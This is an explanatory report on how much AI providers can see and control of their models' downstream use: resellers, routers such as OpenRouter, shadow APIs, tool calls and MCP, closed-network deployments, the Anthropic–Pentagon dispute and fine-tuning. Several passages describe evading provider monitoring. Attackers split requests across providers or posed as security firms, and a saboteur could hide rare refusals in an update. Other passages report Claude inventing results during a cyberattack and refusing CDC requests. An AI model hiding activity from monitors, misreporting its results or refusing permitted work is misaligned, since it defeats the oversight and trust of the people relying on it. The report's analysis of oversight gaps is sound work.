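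Customers must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. In principle, Anthropic could ask every Bedrock customer whether its product sorts emergency patients, but in practice it needs to know who the customer is and have a reason to ask. The usual reasons include a suspicious prompt or an odd traffic pattern, and AWS would have the records of these, if anyone has kept them.

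AWS looks for violations of the model provider's policies as well as its own. If it finds a possible violation, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask how the customer is using Bedrock. It can suspend a customer who breaks the terms or doesn't reply. Anthropic's terms also allow Anthropic to suspend a customer it reasonably believes is violating the usage policy. But AWS runs the service, so Anthropic would probably have to ask AWS to do it, as it did when it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone in June. Unlike that withdrawal, suspending one customer would require Anthropic to know which customer to suspend.

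### Further resellers and software vendors

Suppose a patient-records company licenses the triage software and sells it to hospitals under its own brand. Anthropic's terms would probably allow this, because customers may build the service into products for others, although they may not resell the service itself without approval. The AWS account still belongs to the integrator. The integrator may know only that the records company has 60 hospital clients, and the records company may not know which model the integrator uses.

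To find out which hospitals rely on Claude for triage, Anthropic might first have to ask AWS for the integrator's name. The integrator would then have to ask the records company for a list of hospitals, and someone at each hospital would have to explain what the software does there. Anthropic's contract obliges only the integrator to help. The records company might treat its client list as confidential, and a hospital that bought "triage software" may not know Anthropic is involved.

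AWS also builds its own products on Bedrock. In June, its service terms named 28 services that may have features powered by Bedrock, including Amazon Connect Health and AWS HealthScribe. The list does not show which model runs each feature. If one of these features ran on Claude, AWS would be both the cloud host and the integrator, and a clinic using it would be AWS's customer. Anthropic might then see the clinic's use only as part of Amazon's own use.

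## What do model routers and aggregators hide?

A model router puts its own account between the customer and the provider, whereas each Bedrock customer has its own AWS account and accepts Anthropic's terms. OpenRouter, a public router, offers more than 300 models served by over 60 companies, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). An integrator can reach all of these models with one OpenRouter account, and OpenAI or Anthropic may then see the integrator's requests only as part of OpenRouter's traffic.

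### What happens to a routed request

Suppose the triage integrator buys model access through OpenRouter. Its software sends the nurse's note to OpenRouter with the integrator's OpenRouter key. The integrator usually names a model, and OpenRouter picks a host that offers it, based on price or availability. The integrator can also list fallback models in case the first one fails, or let OpenRouter choose the model.

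The router then sends the note on, normally under its own key. The provider does not receive the integrator's name, payment details or network address at this step. It returns the answer with a token count, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the integrator's prepaid credits.

Customers can also give OpenRouter their own key from a provider and manage their costs and usage limits through their account with that provider. OpenRouter charges pay-as-you-go customers nothing for this on the first $25,000 of usage a month, and 5% above that.

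| Information | What the router gets | What the provider gets under the router's key | What the provider gets under the customer's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | The integrator's | The router's | The integrator's |
| Text of the request | All of it, in transit | All of it | All of it |
| End user | A string chosen by the integrator, if it sends one | A hashed identity, if the provider requires one | Probably the same |
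| Network address | The integrator's server | The router's server | The router's server |
| Other models the integrator uses | All those it reaches through the router | None | None |

If another company hosts an open-weight model, even the text goes only to that host, and the company that trained the model receives nothing.

Fallbacks can hide how much a customer depends on a provider. Suppose the integrator uses Claude and lists a Google model as its fallback. Google would receive no requests for months, then a few hours of medical notes while Claude was down. The hospital's queue would depend entirely on Google's model during those hours, but the traffic would look like a brief trial to Google.

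The router also doesn't change what a provider stores. OpenRouter lets customers restrict requests to hosts with zero data retention, but it says some Google models don't qualify because Google may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule should cover routed requests too, so Anthropic could hold a month of triage notes without knowing which company sent them.

### What a provider can block

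OpenRouter's enterprise customers must agree to the terms of each model's provider, and OpenRouter's *Terms of Service Enterprise* makes the customers solely responsible for violations. The provider's usage policy therefore formally applies to these customers, but the provider may have no list of the companies that have agreed to it.

If the provider detects a violation, it can block the hashed identity that OpenRouter sends. OpenRouter warns that one user's violation can affect the whole account if the application doesn't send end-user identifiers. One nurse, or someone with a stolen login, could then stop the triage software in every hospital that uses it. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier.

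Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a router that handles identifiers differently. Its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the router forwards the application's own identifier for a user to whichever of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta serves the request. The identifier stays the same if the request falls back to another provider, so two providers could recognise the same user by comparing records, although neither would know who the user was.

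### Company gateways and consumer products

A large company can run a gateway on its own servers instead of using a public router. All its departments send their requests through the gateway, which typically holds the company's own keys for each provider. If the company is a bank, the provider knows that the bank is the customer, but not whether a request came from a staff chatbot or a fraud check. The bank could let the provider tell them apart by giving each department its own key.

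Consumer products can also hide the individual user. DuckDuckGo's chat service, Duck.ai, is meant to give people anonymous access to models from several companies. It removes IP addresses and other personal metadata before it contacts a provider, so requests appear to come from DuckDuckGo.

Some products switch models without telling the user, perhaps to save money or to get around an outage. A hospital that buys such a product may not know which company's model wrote yesterday's summaries. If a summary left out a patient's chest pain, the hospital would need the integrator's logs to find out which provider to tell.

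### What OpenRouter learns about the application

OpenRouter's *App Attribution* describes optional headers (short labels attached to a request) that an application can use to give OpenRouter its web address, name and category. An application must send its address to appear in OpenRouter's public rankings. A new application can opt out of being listed, but OpenRouter still tracks its usage. The page doesn't mention passing any of these headers to model providers.

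The headers would reveal little about the triage software anyway. OpenRouter's categories include coding agents, legal tools, games and roleplay, but none for medicine. It drops any category it doesn't recognise, so the integrator might have to label its product a "writing-assistant".

Providers can look up some of the applications that use their models on OpenRouter's website, where each model's page lists the public applications using it most. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used these weekly lists to examine which applications use which models, and notes that some applications don't let OpenRouter display their usage. The lists rank applications by tokens, so a roleplay game with long conversations could rank far above software that uses short notes to order an emergency queue.

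OpenRouter knows more about its customers than about what they write. Its April 2025 *Privacy Policy* covers contact details, purchase records and IP addresses. It stores metadata for every request, such as token counts and response times, but by default it doesn't store prompts or answers. The main exceptions are suspected child abuse material and hosts that may retain text to prevent abuse. Customers can also choose to have their text logged, or let OpenRouter use it in return for a 1% discount. In the triage example, OpenRouter would know who the integrator is and the provider might hold the notes, but neither would have both unless the integrator opted in to logging or used its own provider key.

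### OpenRouter's usage study

A router handles requests to competing models, so it can compare them in ways that no single provider can. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Their data covered billions of requests over about two years, but most of the analysis focused on November 2024 to November 2025. They had access only to metadata, such as the model, the time and the number of tokens, and not to prompts or answers.

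To find out what people used the models for, the researchers relied on labels OpenRouter had produced separately. OpenRouter took a random sample of about 0.25% of requests and ran up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt through a Google text classifier. The researchers then grouped the labels into categories such as programming, roleplay and health. If the triage software sent 2,000 notes a day, the sample would include about five of them, probably under "health", and nothing would link them to the integrator.

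Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late November, though the starting figure is uncertain because consistent labels only became available in May. Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025, and roleplay made up roughly half of their use. Programming and technology accounted for over 80% of Claude's traffic, whereas roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's.

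A provider could calculate some of these figures for its own models, but it couldn't compare them with its competitors'. Anthropic, for example, knows what it earns from programmers who use its models through OpenRouter. Only OpenRouter could tell it that those earnings were more than 60% of all spending on programming on the platform for most of the period, and that the share fell below 60% in the week of 17 November.

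OpenRouter can also follow customers when they leave one provider's models for another's. In some groups of DeepSeek users, the share still active fell and later rose again. Aubakirova and colleagues infer that these users tried other models and came back. From its own records, DeepSeek would see them leave and return without knowing which models they had used in between.

The study comes closest to measuring dependence in its analysis of which users stay. About 40% of those who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than in later groups. Aubakirova and colleagues think these users had built the models into their systems and would find it hard to switch. They may be right, but the analysis only counts whether a user came back, so it can't distinguish a hobbyist who returns every month from a hospital whose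 queue would stop without the model.

The results describe OpenRouter's customers rather than AI use in general. Aubakirova and colleagues say their data excludes enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems, which are likely to include much of the critical work. The category figures may also leave out cautious customers. The study says OpenRouter categorised prompts only from customers who had opted in, while OpenRouter's current documentation says it also categorises a sample of other customers' prompts and stores the labels anonymously. If the study's account is right, a hospital supplier that refused to share data would be missing from the category figures.

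OpenRouter also shares some of its data with outsiders. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) uses 90 days of OpenRouter's daily request and token totals for six families of models. Such totals show how demand moves between companies, but not who the customers are or what they do.

### Unofficial sellers

Some sellers offer access to a provider's models without the provider's permission. They can open many accounts under different names and spread buyers' requests across them. The provider then sees what look like many small customers, but each account combines requests from unrelated buyers. If the provider closes one account, the seller can move those buyers to another.

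Buyers may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer official models indirectly and without regional limits. The researchers found 17 of these services used across 187 academic papers. They compared three with the official APIs on usefulness and safety, and ran fingerprint tests, which check whether answers match those expected from a particular model. The services often behaved differently from the official APIs, and the fingerprints of some endpoints suggested that the seller had substituted another model.

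Three services are too few to show how common substitution is. Different behaviour doesn't prove substitution either, since a seller might have added its own system prompt or changed the settings. The fingerprints are stronger evidence. If a provider tries to find its critical customers by asking companies which model they use, some could give the wrong answer because they believe their product runs on GPT or Claude when the seller has been giving them something else.

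### One workflow across several providers

An integrator may also use several models for a single task, choosing a cheap one for easy steps and a better one for hard steps. Aubakirova and colleagues expect developers to combine models this way. The market shares they report can't show how many developers already do, because the shares could be the same even if every customer used only one model.

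Suppose the triage integrator splits its work among four providers:

| Step | What the provider receives | What the request looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A transcribes the nurse's dictation | A minute of speech | Medical dictation |
| Provider B translates the patient's words | Two sentences in Portuguese | A traveller's phrasebook |
| Provider C summarises the note | The full note in English | Medical record-keeping |
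| Provider D checks the summary for missing symptoms | The note and the summary | A test of summary quality |

The integrator's own code then uses the checked summary to place the patient in the queue. C and D receive enough text to suspect that it comes from an emergency department, but B has almost no chance of recognising this. Yet if B withdrew its translation model, patients who speak only Portuguese might wait longer or end up in the wrong place. B could not know this in advance, even if it kept every request it received.

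If all four calls go through one router, its operator can see them arrive in the same order within a few seconds, day and night. That would be good evidence of an automated process that someone relies on, but the metadata alone wouldn't show that the process sorts patients.

Splitting work also helps attackers. If an attacker spreads 40 mildly suspicious requests across several providers instead of several accounts at one provider, no provider can link them all by comparing its own accounts.

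Anthropic's 30-day rule, meant to catch attacks that span multiple requests, can only help with requests that reach Anthropic. A router that carried all 40 requests would be better able to connect them. OpenRouter already screens requests for child abuse material, including those under zero data retention (ZDR), so it could probably keep a running misuse score for each customer without storing the text.

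## What can a provider see of an agent's actions on a customer's machines?

The triage software uses a model only to produce text. Other products let the model trigger actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or changing a patient's record, through tools, which are programs that the integrator describes to the model. If a tool runs on the customer's computers, the provider sees the model's request and the response from the customer's software, but not the action itself.

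### One tool call, step by step

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the integrator's software sends the model a message and a schema for each tool, giving its name, purpose and required inputs. To use a tool, the model returns a structured request. The software may or may not run the tool, and it sends back a result along with the conversation so far. The loop repeats until the model makes no more tool requests. OpenAI documents the same steps, and Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* explains that the application controls how and where the functions run.

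Suppose the triage integrator also sells an assistant for hospital wards. A doctor types, "Lower the warfarin in bed 12 to 4 mg a day." Warfarin is a blood thinner.

| Step | What the provider sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| The software sends the doctor's sentence and describes two tools, "get_orders" and "change_order" | The sentence and both descriptions | Whether the person typing may prescribe |
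| The model asks for "get_orders" with bed 12 as the input | The request | Whether the software runs it |
| The software returns "warfarin, 5 mg daily" | Those words | Anything the software left out |
| The model asks for "change_order" with a dose of 4 mg | The request | Whether a pharmacist checks, edits or blocks it |
| The software returns "OK" | "OK" | Whether the record changed |
| The model writes "The dose is now 4 mg" | That sentence | Which dose the nurse gives |

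Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires a tool result to include the ID of the request it answers. The content is optional, and so is the error flag, which the customer's software sets. The ward software might send "OK" once the record has changed, or as soon as the change joins a pharmacist's queue, so "OK" alone doesn't show the provider whether the record has changed. If the software sends no result, the provider's record ends with the request. The doctor may have cancelled the change, or the software may have made it without needing anything more from the model.

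Even so, the provider learns more about the ward assistant than about the triage software, because the tool's name and inputs show that the product changes medication orders. Anthropic advises developers to use a tool call for any decision their code would otherwise extract by searching the model's text. The triage integrator's code searches the text this way. If the model had a queue tool instead, the provider would see every move it requested.

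### Where the tool runs

| Tool | What the provider sees |
|---|---|
| Web search or code that the provider runs | The request, the run and the output |
| A program on the customer's machines | The request and whatever the software returns |
| An outside service that the provider calls through the Model Context Protocol | The service's address, its list of tools, the request and the answer |
| The same kind of service, called by the customer's software | The request and whatever the software returns |
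| The customer's screen | The requested clicks and typing, and the screenshots the software sends |

When Anthropic runs the tool, the model may do several web searches before the customer's software receives anything, so the software can't alter the results between searches. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

Anthropic also publishes schemas for some tools that run on the customer's machines, including one for shell commands, which are typed instructions to an operating system. Because Anthropic wrote these schemas, it knows what a model's request to use one of the tools means. If the model asks to delete a folder, Anthropic can read the command, but the command may not show whether the folder is on a hospital's main server or in a temporary copy that the software discards an hour later.

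The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common format for connecting models to tools. A company offers its tools through an MCP server, and any application with an MCP client can list and call them. How much the provider sees depends on who runs the client. With Anthropic's *MCP connector*, Anthropic runs the client and contacts the server directly, so the server's response reaches Anthropic without passing through the integrator's software first. A server can change its tools at any time, and a beta feature from September 2026 records the list of tools each server returns.

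A hospital is unlikely to use the connector for patient records, because Anthropic excludes it from ZDR and lists it as ineligible under HIPAA. The connector can also reach only servers exposed to the public internet. The ward assistant's software would therefore probably run the MCP client itself. The application can start the server as a subprocess on the same computer, according to AAIF, a Linux Foundation project. Privacy rules thus encourage customers to do some of the most sensitive work in the arrangement where the provider sees least.

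An agent can also operate ordinary programs through the screen. The customer's software sends a screenshot, the model outputs an instruction to click or type, and the software carries it out and sends a new screenshot. A screenshot can show things that a tool result would leave out, such as the name of the records program, the doctor's login or a banner that says "training environment". But the software controls when it takes each screenshot and could crop it. A click instruction may contain little more than a position on the screen, so without the screenshots the provider would have a list of clicks and wouldn't know what the buttons did.

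### What the provider cannot infer

Later requests sometimes contain clues about whether an action took place. If the ward assistant reads the order again and the software returns 4 mg, the change probably went through. Clues about permissions are weaker. A "not authorised" error shows one thing the assistant's account can't do, but a successful call could come from an account that can change only this patient's orders or from one that can delete every record in the hospital.

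The provider may also be unable to tell whether a person approved the action. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tool calls, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require any particular way of doing this. When OpenAI contacts an MCP server on an integrator's behalf, it lets the integrator set approval to "never". If the integrator leaves approval on, its software has to send a yes or no, but it can send "yes" without asking anyone. The provider can also see an agent that seems to act alone when a person is in fact checking its work, such as a pharmacist who reviews every change after the software has replied "OK".

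Test systems and live ones can produce identical traffic. A hospital testing the assistant on invented patients would use the same tools and realistic doses, because a test is more useful when it resembles real work on the ward. In both cases, the provider's record ends before any dose would be given.

The customer can keep a fuller record. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes traces that follow a tool call from the application through the MCP server to any systems the server calls. These traces would normally go to the customer's own monitoring system, but many customers may not have them. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that many MCP implementations keep no logs or only minimal ones. A hospital using one of these might be unable to answer its provider's questions. The guidance also warns that a server the user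 has already approved can often gain new abilities without further approval.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API to study what agents do with its models. Claude read each call with its context, including the system prompt and earlier messages, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

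Claude judged that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It found some human involvement in 73% of calls, with a lower share on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). It classed 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats the human-involvement figures as upper bounds. When researchers checked by hand, Claude's findings of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a person's message may appear in the text only because the agent is moderating it. The researchers also say they can't see later human review in the customer's systems. The 73% is therefore an upper bound only on involvement visible in the text, and it excludes the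 pharmacist who reviews orders afterwards.

The figure for irreversible actions has a similar weakness. A classifier could reasonably call a change to a medication order reversible because a doctor can change the order back, but a nurse may already have given a dose that can't be undone.

Some groups of calls came close to critical work. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, and calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone had executed the trades, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations.

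Anthropic also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one agent's session, so the researchers sampled single calls, which favours agents that make many calls. A coding agent that takes 200 calls to fix a bug would contribute 100 times as many calls as a hospital agent that takes two to change a dose. This is partly why software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample. The researchers also excluded groups with too few customers or distinct calls, so a critical use shared by only a handful of hospitals might not appear.

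The study shows much more about Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, because Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were still watching. Anthropic can count these approvals and interruptions because they happen inside its own product, whereas in the ward assistant they would happen inside the integrator's product.

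### The espionage campaign of 2025

A provider can find out more when its staff investigate particular accounts. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code and MCP servers to run mostly standard, open-source hacking tools. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and their software split each attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time, so Anthropic noticed only because the activity went on for so long. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

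Anthropic could use the traffic to describe the attack in stages, from the first network scans to the sorting of stolen data. It also estimated that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. At the peak, the attackers' software sent thousands of requests at several operations per second, faster than a person could work. Claude received far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic took as evidence that it was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

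Request rates are strong evidence that a program was driving Claude, but much weaker evidence of Claude's share of the whole campaign, because Anthropic can see only the use of Claude. If the attackers also worked by hand or used another company's model, an estimate based on Claude traffic would leave out that work and overstate Claude's share.

Claude's messages were an unreliable guide to whether the attacks had worked, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. For instance, it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets but validated only a handful of successful intrusions, and it doesn't explain how it validated them. Some of the confirmation may have come from the affected organisations and authorities it contacted, since a victim's logs can show that someone got in.

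Critics objected that outsiders couldn't check the account. Security firms often publish traces of an attack, such as IP addresses, web domains and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, which other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic's report contains none of these, and it doesn't give the evidence for attributing the attack to China. Anthropic may be right, but readers have to take its word for who the attackers were and how many intrusions succeeded.

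## What can a provider see or change when its model runs on a closed network?

Some customers won't send their text to a provider or an ordinary public cloud. An intelligence agency can't put its secrets on the internet, and some hospitals and banks want to keep their records in their own buildings. A provider can still sell to them by moving the model to where the data is, but it then has to deliver the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to machines it doesn't run.

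| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Does usage data return? | How updates arrive | Can the provider switch the model off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated cloud region for one type of customer | Provider or cloud host | Billing data does; text may, depending on the terms | Over the network | Usually, alone or through the cloud host |
| Government cloud cut off from the internet | Cloud host or customer, inside the closed network | Only what the customer releases | As new files, after security checks | Not from outside |
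| Appliance on the customer's premises | Customer has the machine, usually with encrypted weights | Only what the customer exports | As files the operator loads | Not remotely, but a licence can expire |
| Licensed weights | Customer | Only what the customer reports | As files the customer chooses to install | No, except by ending the licence |

In 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 into its Top Secret government cloud, which has no internet connection. Since 2025, Google has sold Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, hardware that can run in a customer's data centre with no link to Google. The French company Mistral and Canada's Cohere license proprietary models to customers that run them on their own servers. US national security agencies use special models called Claude Gov, which they get through Anthropic's partner platforms.

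If the hospital ran its triage software on an appliance like Google's, the nurse's note would never leave the building. The provider might know that it had supplied a hospital, or only that it had supplied the integrator.

### How providers protect weights on a customer's hardware

Weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Encryption protects them on disk, but the processor has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing, which can keep a customer's prompts from the provider's staff, can also keep the provider's weights from the customer. A typical design has four steps:

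1. The provider encrypts the weights and ships them without the key.
2. When the machine starts, its hardware produces an attestation of the software it is running.
3. A key service checks the attestation against a list of software the provider has approved, and releases the key if they match. On a closed network, this service has to run inside the network.
4. The hardware decrypts the weights in protected memory that the customer's administrators can't read.

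Google uses this feature of Nvidia's processors for Gemini on Distributed Cloud. The feature doesn't rule out theft, because a customer with the machine in its own building can try physical attacks that a remote hacker can't.

The provider can also supply a signed licence file with an end date, after which the software will not load the model. A machine with no outside connection has to rely on its own clock, so the clock must be protected from tampering. An expiry date is a crude way to stop misuse. If a provider refused to renew a hospital's licence because the billing department had broken the rules, the emergency queue could lose its model on the same day as the billing department.

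None of these protections shows the provider how the customer uses the model. The attestation identifies the software on the machine but doesn't show what the hospital does with the summaries. A licence that caps the number of processors gives the provider only an upper limit on use. To learn more, the provider would need a usage log, which the customer would have to agree to release from the closed network.

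Claude Gov has a monitor that logs risk scores for prompts, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't access the scores, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The order comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

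### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the defence department a looser usage policy than it gave commercial customers, allowing foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still banning mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin found that these bans were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

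Anthropic knew the broad categories of use. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, it listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's "mission-critical applications." It probably learned of these uses from contracts and conversations, as it did with the banks.

In autumn 2025, the department wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

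The department argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Judge Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought anything beyond the usage limits. But Michael's worry is understandable, since a commander under attack may have no time to call a supplier.

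On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's term. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March.

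### The use Anthropic asked a contractor about

One of the department's complaints concerned a military operation in which it had used Claude. An unnamed Anthropic executive had commented on that use to a company that supplies the department with operational support software, and Michael said the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, says media reports that Anthropic put in the record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

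Judge Lin's order doesn't explain how the executive knew about the use. Anthropic can't view the department's prompts, so the information must have come from a person or a press report. The record also doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, doubted that the use was legal or moral, or had some other concern. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

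The department's view was that a supplier that questioned a permitted use during active operations might try to prevent a later one. Anthropic could reply that asking a contractor was one of its few ways to find out whether customers were keeping to its limits.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

The two sides gave the courts different accounts of Anthropic's control over Claude:

| Can Anthropic... | The department's position | Anthropic's position |
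|---|---|---|
| see the department's prompts? | Offered no evidence that it can | No |
| alter a model already in use? | Claimed this in March, then stopped relying on it | No, a deployed model can't change on its own and Anthropic can't reach it |
| switch the model off during an operation? | Claimed this in March, then stopped relying on it | No |
| shape the next version? | Yes, and it could hide harmful changes there | It trains each version, but the cloud companies and the department test it before use |

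In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war, and he repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government later told Judge Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Anthropic also told the appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April.

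The government's remaining argument is stronger. A closed network stops a provider from interfering with the current model, but the customer will eventually want a newer one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas made this point at a hearing in May, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different". Ordinary software gets small updates, but Anthropic replaces each Claude model with a newly trained one, which the department would have to assess from scratch.

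Anthropic answered that the department and its cloud suppliers do test each new model. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. This should catch a model that refuses common tasks, but it might miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, which is the kind a saboteur would want. Judge Lin pointed out, however, that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update, so the risk wasn't specific to Anthropic.

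### Two rulings under two laws

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Anthropic had been designated under a law that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the law refers to covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a hostile company.

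On 25 September, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The majority also found that the department acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's speech.

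Writing for the majority, Katsas said Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority noted that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. In one such case in the California record, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

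Katsas's view seems to conflict with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits technically, but the two can be partly reconciled. Training can make a model refuse a request that openly asks it to control a weapon, and that behavior is stored in the weights, so it carries over to any network. But a model given one person's phone records can't determine whether the user has a warrant or is going through the records of everyone in the country. Anthropic also wouldn't know how often its model had refused, or whether users had found a way around the refusals.

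Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, as the words around it do. She warned that the majority's reading could reach any contractor that enforces a limit the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that this reading could cover a software company simply because it can push updates or cut off a customer that doesn't pay.

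The appeals court also accepted the department's wish for a "clean break" instead of a slow and costly system-by-system review of Claude's uses. So even a customer with full access to its own networks may struggle to list where it uses a model. Contractors have received requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and some will have to find out whether software they bought uses Claude. It's unclear whether the ban covers, for instance, an accounting tool that only indirectly supports a defence contract.

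On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Judge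 Lin's ruling blocks the broader ban on doing business with Anthropic.

### OpenAI's cloud-only terms

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safeguards there and keep security-cleared staff involved. Cloud-only supply means the department can't load a model onto a drone. The safeguards are meant to let OpenAI check that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are followed, rather than rely on the contract alone.

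In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He runs a rival company that had just lost the department's business, so his opinion needs other support. Some comes from Claude Gov, which cloud companies helped to supply. It had a monitor, but Anthropic saw neither the prompts nor the monitor's scores. OpenAI's approach will work better only if its staff or software can see the traffic inside the classified cloud and act on it. Cleared staff might be able to do this, but secrecy rules could stop them from telling anyone outside what they find.

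Some of the uses that worry critics also remain possible when a provider supplies its model only through the cloud. A model in a data centre can choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon over a network. For surveillance, a safety classifier would have the same problem as Claude with the phone records.

If OpenAI's safeguards work, they could create a legal problem for the company. A safeguard that blocks a lawful request from a military user changes how the product functions, and under the September ruling OpenAI's good intentions wouldn't matter. The department could then designate OpenAI a supply-chain risk on much the same grounds as it did Anthropic.

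## Can a fine-tuned model be traced to the model it came from?

A customer that holds a model's weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The maker of the resulting model, called a derivative, can give it a new name and leave out the old one. Some providers also offer fine-tuning on their own machines, where they learn far more about the derivative.

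Suppose the triage integrator has 5,000 old notes with summaries that its staff have corrected, and wants a model that writes summaries like these. If it uses a provider's fine-tuning service, it uploads the examples, the provider trains and hosts the new model, and the integrator calls it through the API. The provider knows from its own records which model the new one came from. It also receives 5,000 samples of the work the integrator wants done, which show the integrator's purpose better than any single request could. OpenAI would keep these samples even if the integrator were a ZDR customer.

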